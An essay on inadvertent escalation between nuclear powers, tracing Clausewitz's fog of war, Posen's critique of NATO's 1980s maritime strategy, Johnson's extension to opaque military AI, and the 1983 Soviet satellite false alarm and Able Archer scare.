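# The fog of war, opaque AI and offensive military doctrine as causes of inadvertent escalation

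## Uncertainty in war, opaque machines and offensive plans

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other to see as crossing a threshold, and the conflict grows as a result. For example, a government may order an air strike that it regards as routine, while its opponent takes the strike for the start of something much larger. In the 1980s the American political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear in this way without either side wanting it. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) revisits the argument in the context of artificial intelligence. The debate takes its terms from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, Cold War strategists and, more recently, computer science.

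### Clausewitz on uncertainty and friction

Carl von Clausewitz estimated in *On War* that uncertainty hides three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends. Learning more can make a commander less certain, because commanders learn of changes one at a time, and each new fact is usually enough to cast doubt on the plan but too little to justify a new one.

In his chapter on intelligence, Clausewitz writes that many reports in war are contradictory, more are false, and most are doubtful. Frightened people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on. He thought an inexperienced officer was lucky when reports contradicted each other, because the contradiction prompted closer scrutiny. The danger was greater when each report confirmed and coloured the last, until the officer made an urgent decision based on a series of errors. He advised such an officer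 to lean deliberately towards hope rather than fear. Elsewhere he compares planning in war to working in twilight, which, like fog or moonlight, makes things look bigger and stranger than they are. On this account, uncertainty both hides the facts and distorts them, and the distortion tends to make them look more alarming.

Friction, as distinct from the fog of war, is Clausewitz's term for the many small failures that make simple things difficult in war. His example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before night, but finds no fresh horses, then hills, then bad roads, and is glad to arrive at all. An army is even more prone to delay because it consists of individuals, any one of whom can hold it up. Clausewitz's chapter on friction also mentions fog, but there he means actual weather, which keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from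 reaching the general.

Clausewitz never wrote the phrase "fog of war", but he did write that three-quarters of the things on which action in war is based lie in a fog (*Nebel*) of uncertainty, which the older English translation turns into "clouds". As a military term, the phrase goes back at least to the 1890s. Shapiro (2007), in *More Re: "Fog of War"*, found a notice in *The Times* of 24 March 1896 for a lecture of that title by a Colonel Lonsdale Hale. Hale meant a commander's ignorance about friends as well as foes, which is still the useful sense. According to Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war*, the historian Eugenia Kiesling argued in a 2001 article, "On War Without the Fog", that Clausewitz made far more of friction than of fog, and was right to. The two overlap, since Clausewitz counted the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction.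 But Kiesling's emphasis is a fair warning against expecting too much from sensors, because a better picture of the battlefield doesn't help a battalion stuck in the mud.

### Kinds of escalation

In 2004 the US Air Force ran a war game in which escalation got out of control, surprising both the players and the people running the game. The Air Force then commissioned a study from RAND, an American research institute. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues,abides as the source of most of the definitions now in use. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. This definition is hard to apply mainly because thresholds depend on what the participants think. Thresholds also change during a war, and a side may cross one without knowing it was there.

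In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly raises the stakes, as when one that is losing at sea bombards its enemy's ports to force a truce. In inadvertent escalation, a state intends the act but does not expect the enemy to see it as an escalation. Suppose an air force destroys a radar to protect its pilots, and the enemy also relied on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. The enemy could take a strike that the pilots' commander considered routine as preparation for a nuclear one. In accidental escalation, nobody in authority intended the act, as when a crew bombs the wrong building or strays over a border. Catalytic escalation involves a third party, such as a state that forges radio traffic to persuade one of two rivals that the other is about to attack.

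Deliberate, accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation have different remedies. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, and training, discipline and clear rules of engagement against accidents. These measures do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, since a government cannot be deterred from crossing a line it does not know about. The remedy for inadvertent escalation is to find out where the enemy's thresholds lie and to state one's own, as the United States did before the 1991 Gulf War when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons. In a catalytic crisis, the remedy is to work out who caused it before anyone retaliates.

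CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history began without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason not to assume that every collision at sea will lead to a major war. The argument applies less to inadvertent escalation as RAND defines it, in which someone authorises an act but misjudges how the enemy will interpret it. Such misjudgements can still escalate a war that leaders chose to enter.

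### The security dilemma and crisis stability

Governments misread each other even in peacetime, and even when they are careful. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. For example, a country that fears invasion might buy missiles to strike the invader's airfields. Its neighbour can see the missiles but not the motive, and because the missiles would work just as well in a surprise attack, it buys missiles too. Both end up less safe than before, although each wanted only protection. The dilemma is more severe when the same weapons suit both attack and defence than when they are clearly useful only for defence.

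Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Suppose a leader believes that the country would suffer 60 units of damage if it struck first, 100 if the enemy struck first, and none if the crisis ended peacefully. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks less damaging once *p* exceeds 0.6. Now suppose the enemy hides its missiles well enough to retaliate almost in full, so that striking first would lead to 95 units of damage. The leader would then need to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack for a first strike to make sense.

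The numbers are invented, and no real leader decides like this, but the calculation separates two dangers that are often confused. False or exaggerated warnings raise *p*, while weapons and plans that reward striking first lower the bar. Either can be harmless alone, and a state with well-hidden forces can wait out many false alarms. Each side's fear can also increase the other's, because the enemy is making the same calculation, and a leader who thinks the enemy is frightened has reason to raise *p*. In the RAND study, this is a particular concern with new nuclear powers, whose few weapons might not survive an attack and whose leaders therefore feel pressure to use them before they are destroyed.

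### Offensive, defensive and deterrent doctrine

A doctrine is a military's settled view of how it will fight. Posen sorts doctrines by what the military tries to do to the enemy. Under an offensive doctrine, it tries to disarm the enemy by destroying the forces the enemy could fight back with. Under a defensive doctrine, it tries to deny the enemy whatever the attack was meant to win, by holding the ground or shooting down the bombers. Under a deterrent doctrine, it may leave the enemy's forces intact, but it threatens to punish an attack so severely that attacking is not worth it.

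Clausewitz held that the aim of warfare was to disarm the enemy, which helps explain why many officers see offensive plans as inherent to war. Between nuclear powers, a state that sets out to disarm its opponent gives that opponent a reason to fire before it loses the means to do so. In the arithmetic above, this lowers the threshold for both sides to strike first. Denial carries less of this risk. RAND's researchers also judge it a more reliable basis for deterrence in a limited war than punishment, because an enemy with more at stake may doubt that the other side would carry out a threat to punish it.

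Whether a military plan is offensive depends on what it does to the enemy, not on how quickly its steps are carried out. An army that spends six months massing on a border to overrun its neighbour has a slow offensive plan, while a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is defensive and works in seconds. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes how hypersonic missiles, which leave defenders very little time, create a demand for still faster defences such as lasers. Fast defences can still kill the wrong people, because they leave less time for anyone to notice a mistake. An offensive plan adds a reward for moving first, so the plan itself creates a reason to hurry, even without an incoming missile.

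RAND found in 2008 that the operational doctrines of both China and the United States stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes. It found little thought in either about how an opponent might react to such strikes in a limited war. Planners on each side seemed to expect that dominating the fight would keep escalation under control.

### What makes a machine opaque

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque when neither users nor developers can reliably see how it gets from an input to an output. A program that follows written rules is easier to inspect because people can read it line by line, and they can check a small statistical model by hand. Wood and Rebera separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it has more internal connections than anyone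 could trace, or because its makers retrain it every few weeks and reviewers can't keep up. It is opaque in principle if nobody could follow the process even with unlimited patience, for instance because no person can identify the meaning of the patterns it has learned from data. Almost every large system trained on data is opaque in both ways.

Opaque AI creates four difficulties for a military user. The most obvious is that the user can't see the reasons for an output. Rondeaux, in *The Algorithmic Fog of War* (2026), imagines a Ukrainian artillery commander with two screens. The army's Delta system ranks one enemy position first and the Kropyva targeting software ranks another first, though both draw on the same stream of reports. The commander has minutes to decide, and neither screen explains its ranking. If two staff officers disagreed, the commander could ask them why. A language model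 will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output of the same process and may not describe how the model produced the first one.

A second difficulty is that the confidence score that often accompanies an output can be misleading. If a system labels a hundred objects as missile launchers, each with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety of them should be launchers. If only sixty are, the system is badly calibrated, but a user cannot tell this from a single label. The score comes out of the same calculation as the label, so the same fault can distort both, even though the score looks like an assessment of the evidence.

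Performance also tends to fall when inputs differ from the data used to train the system. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes a capable system, which can do a task, from a reliable one, which can be expected to do it under varied conditions. Hughes gives two cases of engineers deliberately exploiting this gap: strips of tape made a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and dabs of paint made an image classifier label a toy turtle a rifle. Those systems are now old, and current models handle far more variety, but the shortage of relevant data is harder to fix. Nobody has records of a nuclear exchange between two states to use for training or testing, so a system that advises on the brink of one is operating outside the conditions it was trained and tested on, however well it performed in peacetime.

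Finally, a malfunction can look like enemy interference. Rondeaux recounts that before Russia's offensive near Kharkiv in May 2024, the Starlink satellite connection of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade cut in and out, and the brigade fell back on text messages. When a screen goes blank or a recommendation looks odd, a commander has to guess whether the cause is a software fault, corrupted data or jamming. Ukraine was already at war, so a wrong guess could lose time or lives but could hardly start a war. In a crisis between nuclear powers that have not yet fired, mistaking a crashed warning system for a cyberattack could give one side a reason to fire first.

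All four concern what a system's own commander cannot see. An adversary, by contrast, may not know that the system exists, whether a person or a program ordered a ship to turn, or what would make the program react. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns that the balance of deterrence grows more precarious as states add opaque and unpredictable AI to their arsenals. Deterrence depends on each side being able to predict roughly what the other will do, but even the owner of such a system may be unable to predict how it will act.

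Giving commanders better explanations of an AI system does not make the system any clearer to the enemy. Publishing how it works might reassure the enemy but would also show them how to fool it, so states have good reason to keep their systems obscure to outsiders. A system's owner does not always understand it better than an adversary does. Rondeaux points out that an adversary only has to learn which patterns set the system off, and can do so by trial and observation, whereas the operator needs to know why those patterns matter and whether the data behind them are sound.

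Opaque systems can still be usable. Wood and Rebera argue that trained judgement can make up for much of a machine's opacity, which is close to Clausewitz's view of an officer's role. In their example, a security team's software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but someone watches the footage, sees no weapon and catches the error. This works because the reviewer has separate evidence and enough time to look at it. The reviewer must also be willing to overrule the software, and may not be, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

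### The promise to lift the fog

Armies tried to reduce uncertainty with technology long before AI. At the Somme in 1916, British infantry moved beyond their telephone lines when they left their trenches, and the Royal Flying Corps tried to track them from the air. Geographical Imaginations reproduces an airman's account of the method. The aircraft sounded a klaxon, the infantry lit red flares, and the crew marked the flares on a map. This worked in training, but under fire the infantry stopped lighting flares because they showed the enemy where to shoot.

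The modern hope of seeing through the fog of war dates from the 1990s, when American defence leaders spoke of a "revolution in military affairs". They expected satellites, sensors and computer networks to form a "system of systems" that would give commanders an almost complete view of the battlefield. Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, titled his book with Ed Offley *Lifting the Fog of War*. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) reports that some enthusiasts expected friction to shrink drastically or disappear. Its author, Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer who led part of the official American survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, disagreed and argued that friction would outlast any technology.

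Hughes, an American attack pilot writing in 2020, judged that the networks had not delivered the promised benefits and repeated a commentator's quip that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. Hughes expected AI to disappoint in the same way, partly because each time engineers made fighters easier to fly, air forces gave the pilot a new sensor or weapon to manage, which used up the attention saved. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) concludes more cautiously that new technology appears to reduce some kinds of friction, while it amplifies others and may introduce new ones. The Dutch columnist van der Hoeven (2024) adds that disinformation grew along with the information.

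*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) goes further, arguing that command requires abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation of scattered clues. It holds that machine learning only generalises from past data, and that no amount of data or computing power will close the gap. This argument fits the narrow systems it addressed better than the general models of 2026, which routinely propose and test explanations. The older Clausewitzian objection applies however well a system reasons, because the system relies on reports that an enemy has every incentive to corrupt. Software that merges many feeds into one clean picture may even remove the contradictions between reports that Clausewitz thought an inexperienced officer was lucky to have.

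The optimists were partly right. Rondeaux, a critic of opaque software, credits Delta with transforming the speed and coordination of Ukrainian artillery. Sensors and computing have made it easier to see where things are, but they have done much less to reveal what an opponent intends and which act it would treat as intolerable, and inadvertent escalation depends on both. Between nuclear powers, a clear view also has a drawback that the enthusiasts of the 1990s seldom discussed. A state that can locate all of its rival's missiles could try to destroy them, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to wait before using them.

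## The theory: from NATO's war plans in the 1980s to AI

In the 1980s the US Navy planned to start hunting Soviet missile submarines while a war in Europe was still conventional. The hunt was part of the Maritime Strategy, a plan to carry the fight to the Soviet Union's northern coast, and the Navy published an unclassified version in 1986. Barry Posen had already objected to such operations in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982). He warned that a large conventional war could push leaders into decisions they did not want to make, and that both superpowers had to recognise these pressures to guard against them. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) extended the argument from the far north to the air war over central Europe and control of the Atlantic.

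### Submarines, air defences and radars

The Kola Peninsula, on the Barents Sea next to Norway, was home to the Soviet Northern Fleet and about two-thirds of Soviet ballistic missile submarines, which were meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. Their newer missiles could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, so the Soviet navy planned to keep these submarines nearby in a "bastion", a stretch of sea that attack submarines, ships and aircraft would defend. The attack submarines that threatened NATO's Atlantic convoys used the same ports. The peninsula also had an early-warning radar facing the route American missiles would take.

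Suppose the Soviet Union and its allies have invaded West Germany, and NATO is trying to hold them off without nuclear weapons. American submarines enter the Barents Sea to keep Soviet submarines away from NATO's convoys. A captain who hears another submarine has little time to work out whether it is an attack submarine or one that carries ballistic missiles, and may have orders to sink either kind. If the captain sinks a missile submarine, the naval staff in Moscow will know only that it has failed to report.

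Meanwhile, NATO aircraft over central Europe attack radars and anti-aircraft missiles, because those defences would otherwise shoot down NATO's bombers. Each site they destroy also leaves a gap through which a nuclear bomber could fly. If aircraft from American carriers then bomb the Kola bases and damage the warning radar, Moscow may also get less notice of a missile attack. Posen gave the air war over central Europe its own chapter and built a mathematical model of the campaign against air defences.

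NATO could give a conventional reason for each of these attacks. But to Moscow they would look much like preparation for a disarming nuclear strike, because they would leave the Soviet Union with fewer submarines to retaliate with and less chance of detecting incoming bombers and missiles. Posen later told Filipoff, in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that he had feared the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to warn the Americans to back off. NATO's official policy, Flexible Response, was supposed to prolong the conventional phase of a war, but Posen thought attacking the missile submarines turned that phase into the start of a nuclear counterforce campaign.

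The fog of war would have made this worse because neither government could be sure what was happening at sea. Moscow would not know how many of the submarines it had not heard from had survived, or whether Washington had chosen to sink the others. Washington might not know how many had been sunk either, since its own submarines seldom report while on patrol. A president who wanted to call off the American submarines could not do so at once.

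The security dilemma would have operated even without the fog of war. The US Navy's aim of protecting convoys was defensive, but its methods threatened the weapons the Soviet Union relied on to deter a nuclear attack. Posen thinks the Soviet Union knew exactly what the Navy intended, probably with help from the Walker spy ring, which sold it American naval secrets. That knowledge did not reassure Moscow, and Posen thinks it was the reason for the bastion.

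The offensive plan was the part NATO could most easily have changed. The alliance already had anti-submarine barriers off Norway's North Cape and across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Posen would have relied on them and held the submarine offensive in reserve. Supporters of the offensive replied that threatening the missile submarines would force the Soviet navy to keep its attack submarines at home to guard them. Posen answered that American submarines posed that threat simply by existing, so NATO did not need to send them in. He also expected the US Navy to ask for a surge into the Barents Sea during a crisis, before any fighting, because missile submarines are much easier to follow from port than to find at sea. He worried that such a surge could start an unnecessary war.

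Posen's case has two weaknesses. First, the Soviet Union kept most of its strategic warheads on land, so losing the northern submarines would not have disarmed it. Second, some of the pressure was intentional. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, argued publicly in 1986 that sinking missile submarines would shift the nuclear balance and help to end the war on good terms. If the Navy expected Moscow to negotiate and Moscow fired instead, the escalation would still have been inadvertent, even though the threat to Soviet nuclear forces was deliberate.

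### Why armed forces favour the offensive

In 1984 three American political scientists, Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, each published work on why armed forces prefer to attack. Posen argued that armies, like other large organisations, want resources, independence and predictability. An offensive plan justifies larger forces, and its complexity discourages civilians from interfering. The plan also lets officers fight the battle they have rehearsed instead of reacting to the enemy. In Clausewitz's terms, attacking reduces a commander's uncertainty by increasing the opponent's.

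Officers need not want war for any of this to happen. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) finds no evidence that war benefits armed forces as organisations, and quotes a Tsarist officer's complaint that war "spoils the armies". Officers want civilians to pay for military force, so they exaggerate how hostile the neighbours are and how much an attack could achieve. Civilians or the officers themselves may come to believe these exaggerations.

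The main example is 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet all the major continental powers went to war with offensive plans. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) cites a calculation by the French general Ferdinand Foch. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, the difference is 10,000, so Foch concluded that better guns favoured the attack. His calculation didn't account for attackers having to cross open ground while defenders can shoot from a trench.

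In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder found that the reasons for planning to attack differed by country. French officers were afraid that politicians would reduce the professional army to a training school for reservists. Everyone agreed that French reservists were good only for defence, so the officers insisted that France had to attack. The German army owed its prestige to quick victories in 1866 and 1870 and could not accept that the next war might be a stalemate. Russian commanders disagreed over whether to attack Germany or Austria and ended up too weak on both fronts. The Russian General Staff discounted captured German war games that predicted its defeat at Tannenberg, because it believed that an early attack was necessary to save France.

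In July 1914 these plans made small delays seem disastrous. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Many officials also believed that a country could hide its first steps towards mobilisation for a short but useful time. Each government therefore had a reason to start early and in secret, and to suspect that its rivals had already done so. Mobilisation ran on railway timetables, which suggests that offensive plans can create severe time pressure even without fast machines.

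The events of 1914 are mixed evidence for inadvertent escalation, though. Van Evera concedes that direct evidence of the leaders' motives is scarce, and his own account treats German expansionism as a major cause of the war. Snyder argues that the military planners cared more about security than conquest, which fits the theory better. By 2001 Van Evera had concluded that only Wilhelmine Germany and imperial Japan had suffered full-blown militarism. In other countries, he found that generals restrained civilians about as often as they urged them on.

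Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, tested friction, the security dilemma and the standard theory of military organisations on the Second World War, and found that they predicted events poorly. On the evening Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, although Hitler had ordered restraint at sea. The night was clear, and the liner posed no threat that forced the captain to shoot. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took countermeasures, which German submariners used to argue for unrestricted attacks. A British submarine in a comparable position followed the rules and spared a German liner.

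Legro attributes the difference to military culture, an organisation's beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping, while the Royal Navy had a low opinion of that kind of warfare. This finding counts against the claim that all armed forces are prone to escalation in the same way. It does less to weaken Posen's account of the north, because the US Navy of the 1980s did believe in its offensive and the Soviet Union would have feared losing its weapons, a fear that was missing in the *Athenia* case.

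### Johnson's extension to AI

Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy based in Britain, took Posen's causes of inadvertent escalation and asked how AI would affect each. In a shorter version of the argument, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, he says that all of them still apply in the age of AI. A note in his article lists the relevant traits of the technology: it is brittle, hard to explain, prone to bias, very fast and open to attack. His argument depends more on speed and the flood of information than on opacity.

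According to Johnson, the fog of war raises the risk of inadvertent escalation partly by making military operations harder to control. Leaders may not learn in time that a unit has gone further than they wanted. AI makes this worse by speeding up operations and giving staffs more reports than they can handle, some of them false or politically slanted. Under that strain, people rely on mental shortcuts. In the northern war, a president might have had days to notice that American submarines were sinking missile submarines. With software directing the search, the same losses could come within hours.

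The fog also makes it harder to tell attack from defence. A drone that watches a coast for invaders could also follow a mobile missile launcher, and an observer cannot see which task its software is performing. Johnson adds that rivals have no shared understanding of how serious an attack with cyberweapons or drones is. The American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. One government may place a cyberattack on a military network near the bottom of this ladder, while an opponent that runs its nuclear forces through that network places it near the top.

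Finally, the fog of war increases the fear of a surprise attack. Johnson expects AI to help armed forces track submarines and mobile launchers, and to strengthen cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. Forged reports, perhaps from a third party, that missiles are leaving their bases could add to the alarm. This fear depends more on what a government believes about AI than on what AI can do. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often from outdated or inaccurate figures.

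AI may also sharpen the security dilemma. Forces that depend on data and networks fight better while the networks work, but an enemy can cripple them by attacking those networks. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, one to exploit this weakness and the other to avoid being crippled. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A regional power fighting for its government's survival might therefore take greater risks than the distant superpower attacking it expects.

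Johnson also describes ways AI could reduce the fog of war. Better analysis of sensor data could filter out false alarms, which would particularly help states without advanced warning satellites. AI could also help to verify arms control agreements from satellite images and find weak points in a country's own nuclear command networks. Johnson still concludes that AI will probably make uncertainty and time pressure much worse, without measuring the benefits against the dangers. The model is conceptual, and Johnson calls the effect of new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis "empirically untested".

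### The argument as a causal chain

Posen's theory and Johnson's extension together form a chain of eight links. A link is labeled "observed" if it has occurred somewhere and "argued" if it rests on reasoning.

1. Two nuclear powers fight each other with conventional weapons. Observed: the Soviet Union and China did so in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999.
2. At least one of them plans to win by striking early and deep. Observed: the Maritime Strategy was such a plan, although nobody carried it out.
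3. Some of the targets also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. Observed: this was true of the bases and the radar on the Kola Peninsula.
4. AI makes those targets easier to find and hit, or the enemy believes that it does. Observed for the belief, among the Chinese analysts Johnson cites. Argued for the effect on well-hidden nuclear forces.
5. Commanders have less time and more information than they can check, some of it from systems whose errors they cannot explain. Observed in conventional war, in Ukraine. Argued for a nuclear crisis.
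6. The leaders under attack mistake the conventional campaign for the start of a disarming strike. Argued.
7. They decide that waiting is more dangerous than using nuclear weapons. Argued.
8. The other side answers with nuclear weapons instead of stopping. Argued.

A nuclear exchange would occur only if every link in the chain did. If each of the last three links had an even chance of following from the ones before, one in eight wars that reached the fifth link would end in a nuclear exchange. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how the theory could be right about the danger even if most such wars ended without a nuclear exchange.

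AI enters only in the middle of the causal chain, since it does not have to start the war or choose the plan. A government could therefore break the chain without changing any software, for instance by keeping missile submarines and warning radars off its target list. The barriers Posen preferred in the 1980s were a remedy of this kind.

### How well the theory stands up

The northern war never took place. "Fortunately we never ran the experiment," Posen told Filipoff. He also knew of no thorough search of the Soviet archives that would show whether the Maritime Strategy deterred Moscow, as its supporters believed. Without that evidence, both their belief and his own fear remain unproven.

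The war in Ukraine has partly tested the theory. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applied causes much like Posen's to Russia, added entanglement, and found evidence for all of them. One worry was that NATO's enlargement had brought the alliance closer to the Kola Peninsula. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and strategic bombers at several bases, including one on the peninsula, in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is evidence that attacks on nuclear-related targets do not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had less reason to expect a disarming nuclear strike to follow than if American aircraft had carried out the attacks.

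A broader challenge comes from the political scientist Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*. Among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, Reiter counted only three in which a state went to war because it expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Scholars have since disputed even the 1967 case. Part of Reiter's explanation was that striking first is politically damaging. In October 1973, for example, Israel's government learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but rejected a pre-emptive air strike, largely for fear of losing American support.

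Defenders of the theory can answer that Reiter studied how wars begin, whereas Posen studied how a war already under way turns nuclear. Once a war has started, a government no longer has to worry about looking like the aggressor for firing the first shot. This distinction is fair, but it only partly answers Reiter, because using a nuclear weapon first would still do a government enormous political damage.

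The number of pre-emptive wars also depends on the definition. Van Evera calls a war pre-emptive if a state mobilises early to avoid falling behind and the mobilisation then leads to war, even if nobody attacks out of fear of an imminent attack. This definition would include more crises than Reiter's. Van Evera proposed it eleven years before Reiter's article, so it was not an attempt to defend the theory against Reiter's count.

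Another reply is that the advantage of striking first can help to cause wars that are not themselves pre-emptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* agrees that pre-emptive wars are probably rare, but points out that even a small first-strike advantage leaves less room for a bargain. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 15. Each can expect 35 from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 35 and 65. If striking first adds ten percentage points to a side's chance of winning, each can expect 45 from a surprise attack, and only divisions between 45 and 55 will satisfy both. With an advantage of more than 15 points, no division would satisfy both. A smaller advantage does not cause war by itself, but it makes the two sides more likely to miss a settlement when they misjudge each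 other.

Despite these replies, Reiter's result is a good reason to doubt that fear of attack alone often drives governments to strike. It is weaker evidence about nuclear powers at war with each other, because such wars have been few and limited. The same shortage of cases makes Johnson's model hard to test. The model also allows AI both to increase and to reduce the fog of war, so almost any outcome would fit unless it specified when each effect should prevail. Individual links in the model are easier to check. For example, warning systems have given false alarms, and there are records of what the officers on duty believed and how long they had to decide.

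## False alarms from machines: Soviet missile warning in 1983 and Patriot batteries in 2003

### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites had been in service for about a year when they reported an American attack, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellites, called Oko, could detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, so the satellites added 10 to 15 minutes of warning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' reports before passing them on.

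*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably went wrong. The satellite on watch was about 32,000 kilometres up and saw the missile fields of Montana almost edge-on, at the rim of the earth. Its designers had chosen this shallow angle so that reflected sunlight would pass through more air, which would absorb much of it. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds, with little air above them to dim the light, then reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The system registered one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the light.

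Petrov did not know about the clouds. He heard a siren, saw a count of missiles and, it seems, had the General Staff on the telephone asking for more information. He reported a false alarm, mainly because he expected any American attack to involve far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar readings can't have helped him much at first, since the radars would also have shown nothing in the opening minutes of a real attack.

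Petrov's reasoning relied on what Soviet officers believed about American war plans. The offensive doctrine that made Moscow fear a surprise attack implied a disarming strike, which would need hundreds of warheads at once, so an attack with five missiles looked absurd. If the clouds had produced two hundred false launches, this argument would have failed, and Petrov would have had little reason to doubt the alarm except his distrust of the satellites.

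The historian Simon Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Petrov dismissed the alarm immediately and that the General Staff accepted his conclusion at once. Miles takes their acceptance as a sign that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an attack, since frightened men would have challenged Petrov. Radar would also have contradicted the satellite warning within minutes, and Soviet doctrine required the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, to take part in any decision to strike first. Forden and colleagues point out that it is less clear who could have ordered a launch in response to a warning.

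Petrov believed that the officers who investigated the incident wanted to blame him rather than admit that the satellites had been rushed into service. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite over the Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a second, very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

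Meanwhile, the Soviet security service, the KGB, was trying to detect an attack before any missile was launched, through a project called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, had made early warning of another surprise attack the agency's main task. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a first list of signs to watch for.

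The signs that Miles describes include full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety. Almost all of them have innocent explanations, but the list contained only signs of preparation for war. Officers therefore knew what to report as alarming but had no equivalent list of reassuring facts. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that posts had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could therefore receive a rumour without learning that the sender doubted it.

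In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, described this as a cycle in which anxiety produced reports and the reports produced more anxiety. Its report also describes a computer model that the KGB had used since 1979 to measure the balance of forces. The model combined thousands of military, economic and political figures into a score for Soviet strength relative to the United States, which was fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered their country safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

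The KGB treated such a score as a warning only because it assumed that a strong enough United States might attack. The score did not measure whether Washington wanted a war. The KGB's assumption built the security dilemma into the software, because any American weapons programme, whatever its purpose, would lower the Soviet score and make an attack seem closer.

How much anyone relied on RYAN is disputed. According to the East German and other archives that Miles used, RYAN was still a research project at a KGB institute in 1983, and its final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet party official, said in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and that Soviet systems deserved the same suspicion. The board and Miles may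 partly be describing different things, since a score for the long-term balance is much easier to produce than a warning that an attack is days away. But if Miles is right, the KGB's system for detecting an attack was too incomplete in 1983 to have frightened the leadership.

### Able Archer and the disputed war scare

Six weeks after the satellite alarm, NATO headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer. The scenario began with a Soviet invasion of West Germany and ended in all-out nuclear war. Moscow had some reason to be wary, because it had used exercises in 1968 as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. The advisory board concluded that the exercise had left the Soviets "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Its report was declassified in 2015 with help from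 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

The board had physical evidence for this in the increased activity at Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland during the exercise. It also had a witness, Leonard Perroots, who was then the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe. He had seen the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. Perroots later became convinced that war had been close. If he was right, his restraint helped to prevent war, because each side's alert could have confirmed the other's fears.

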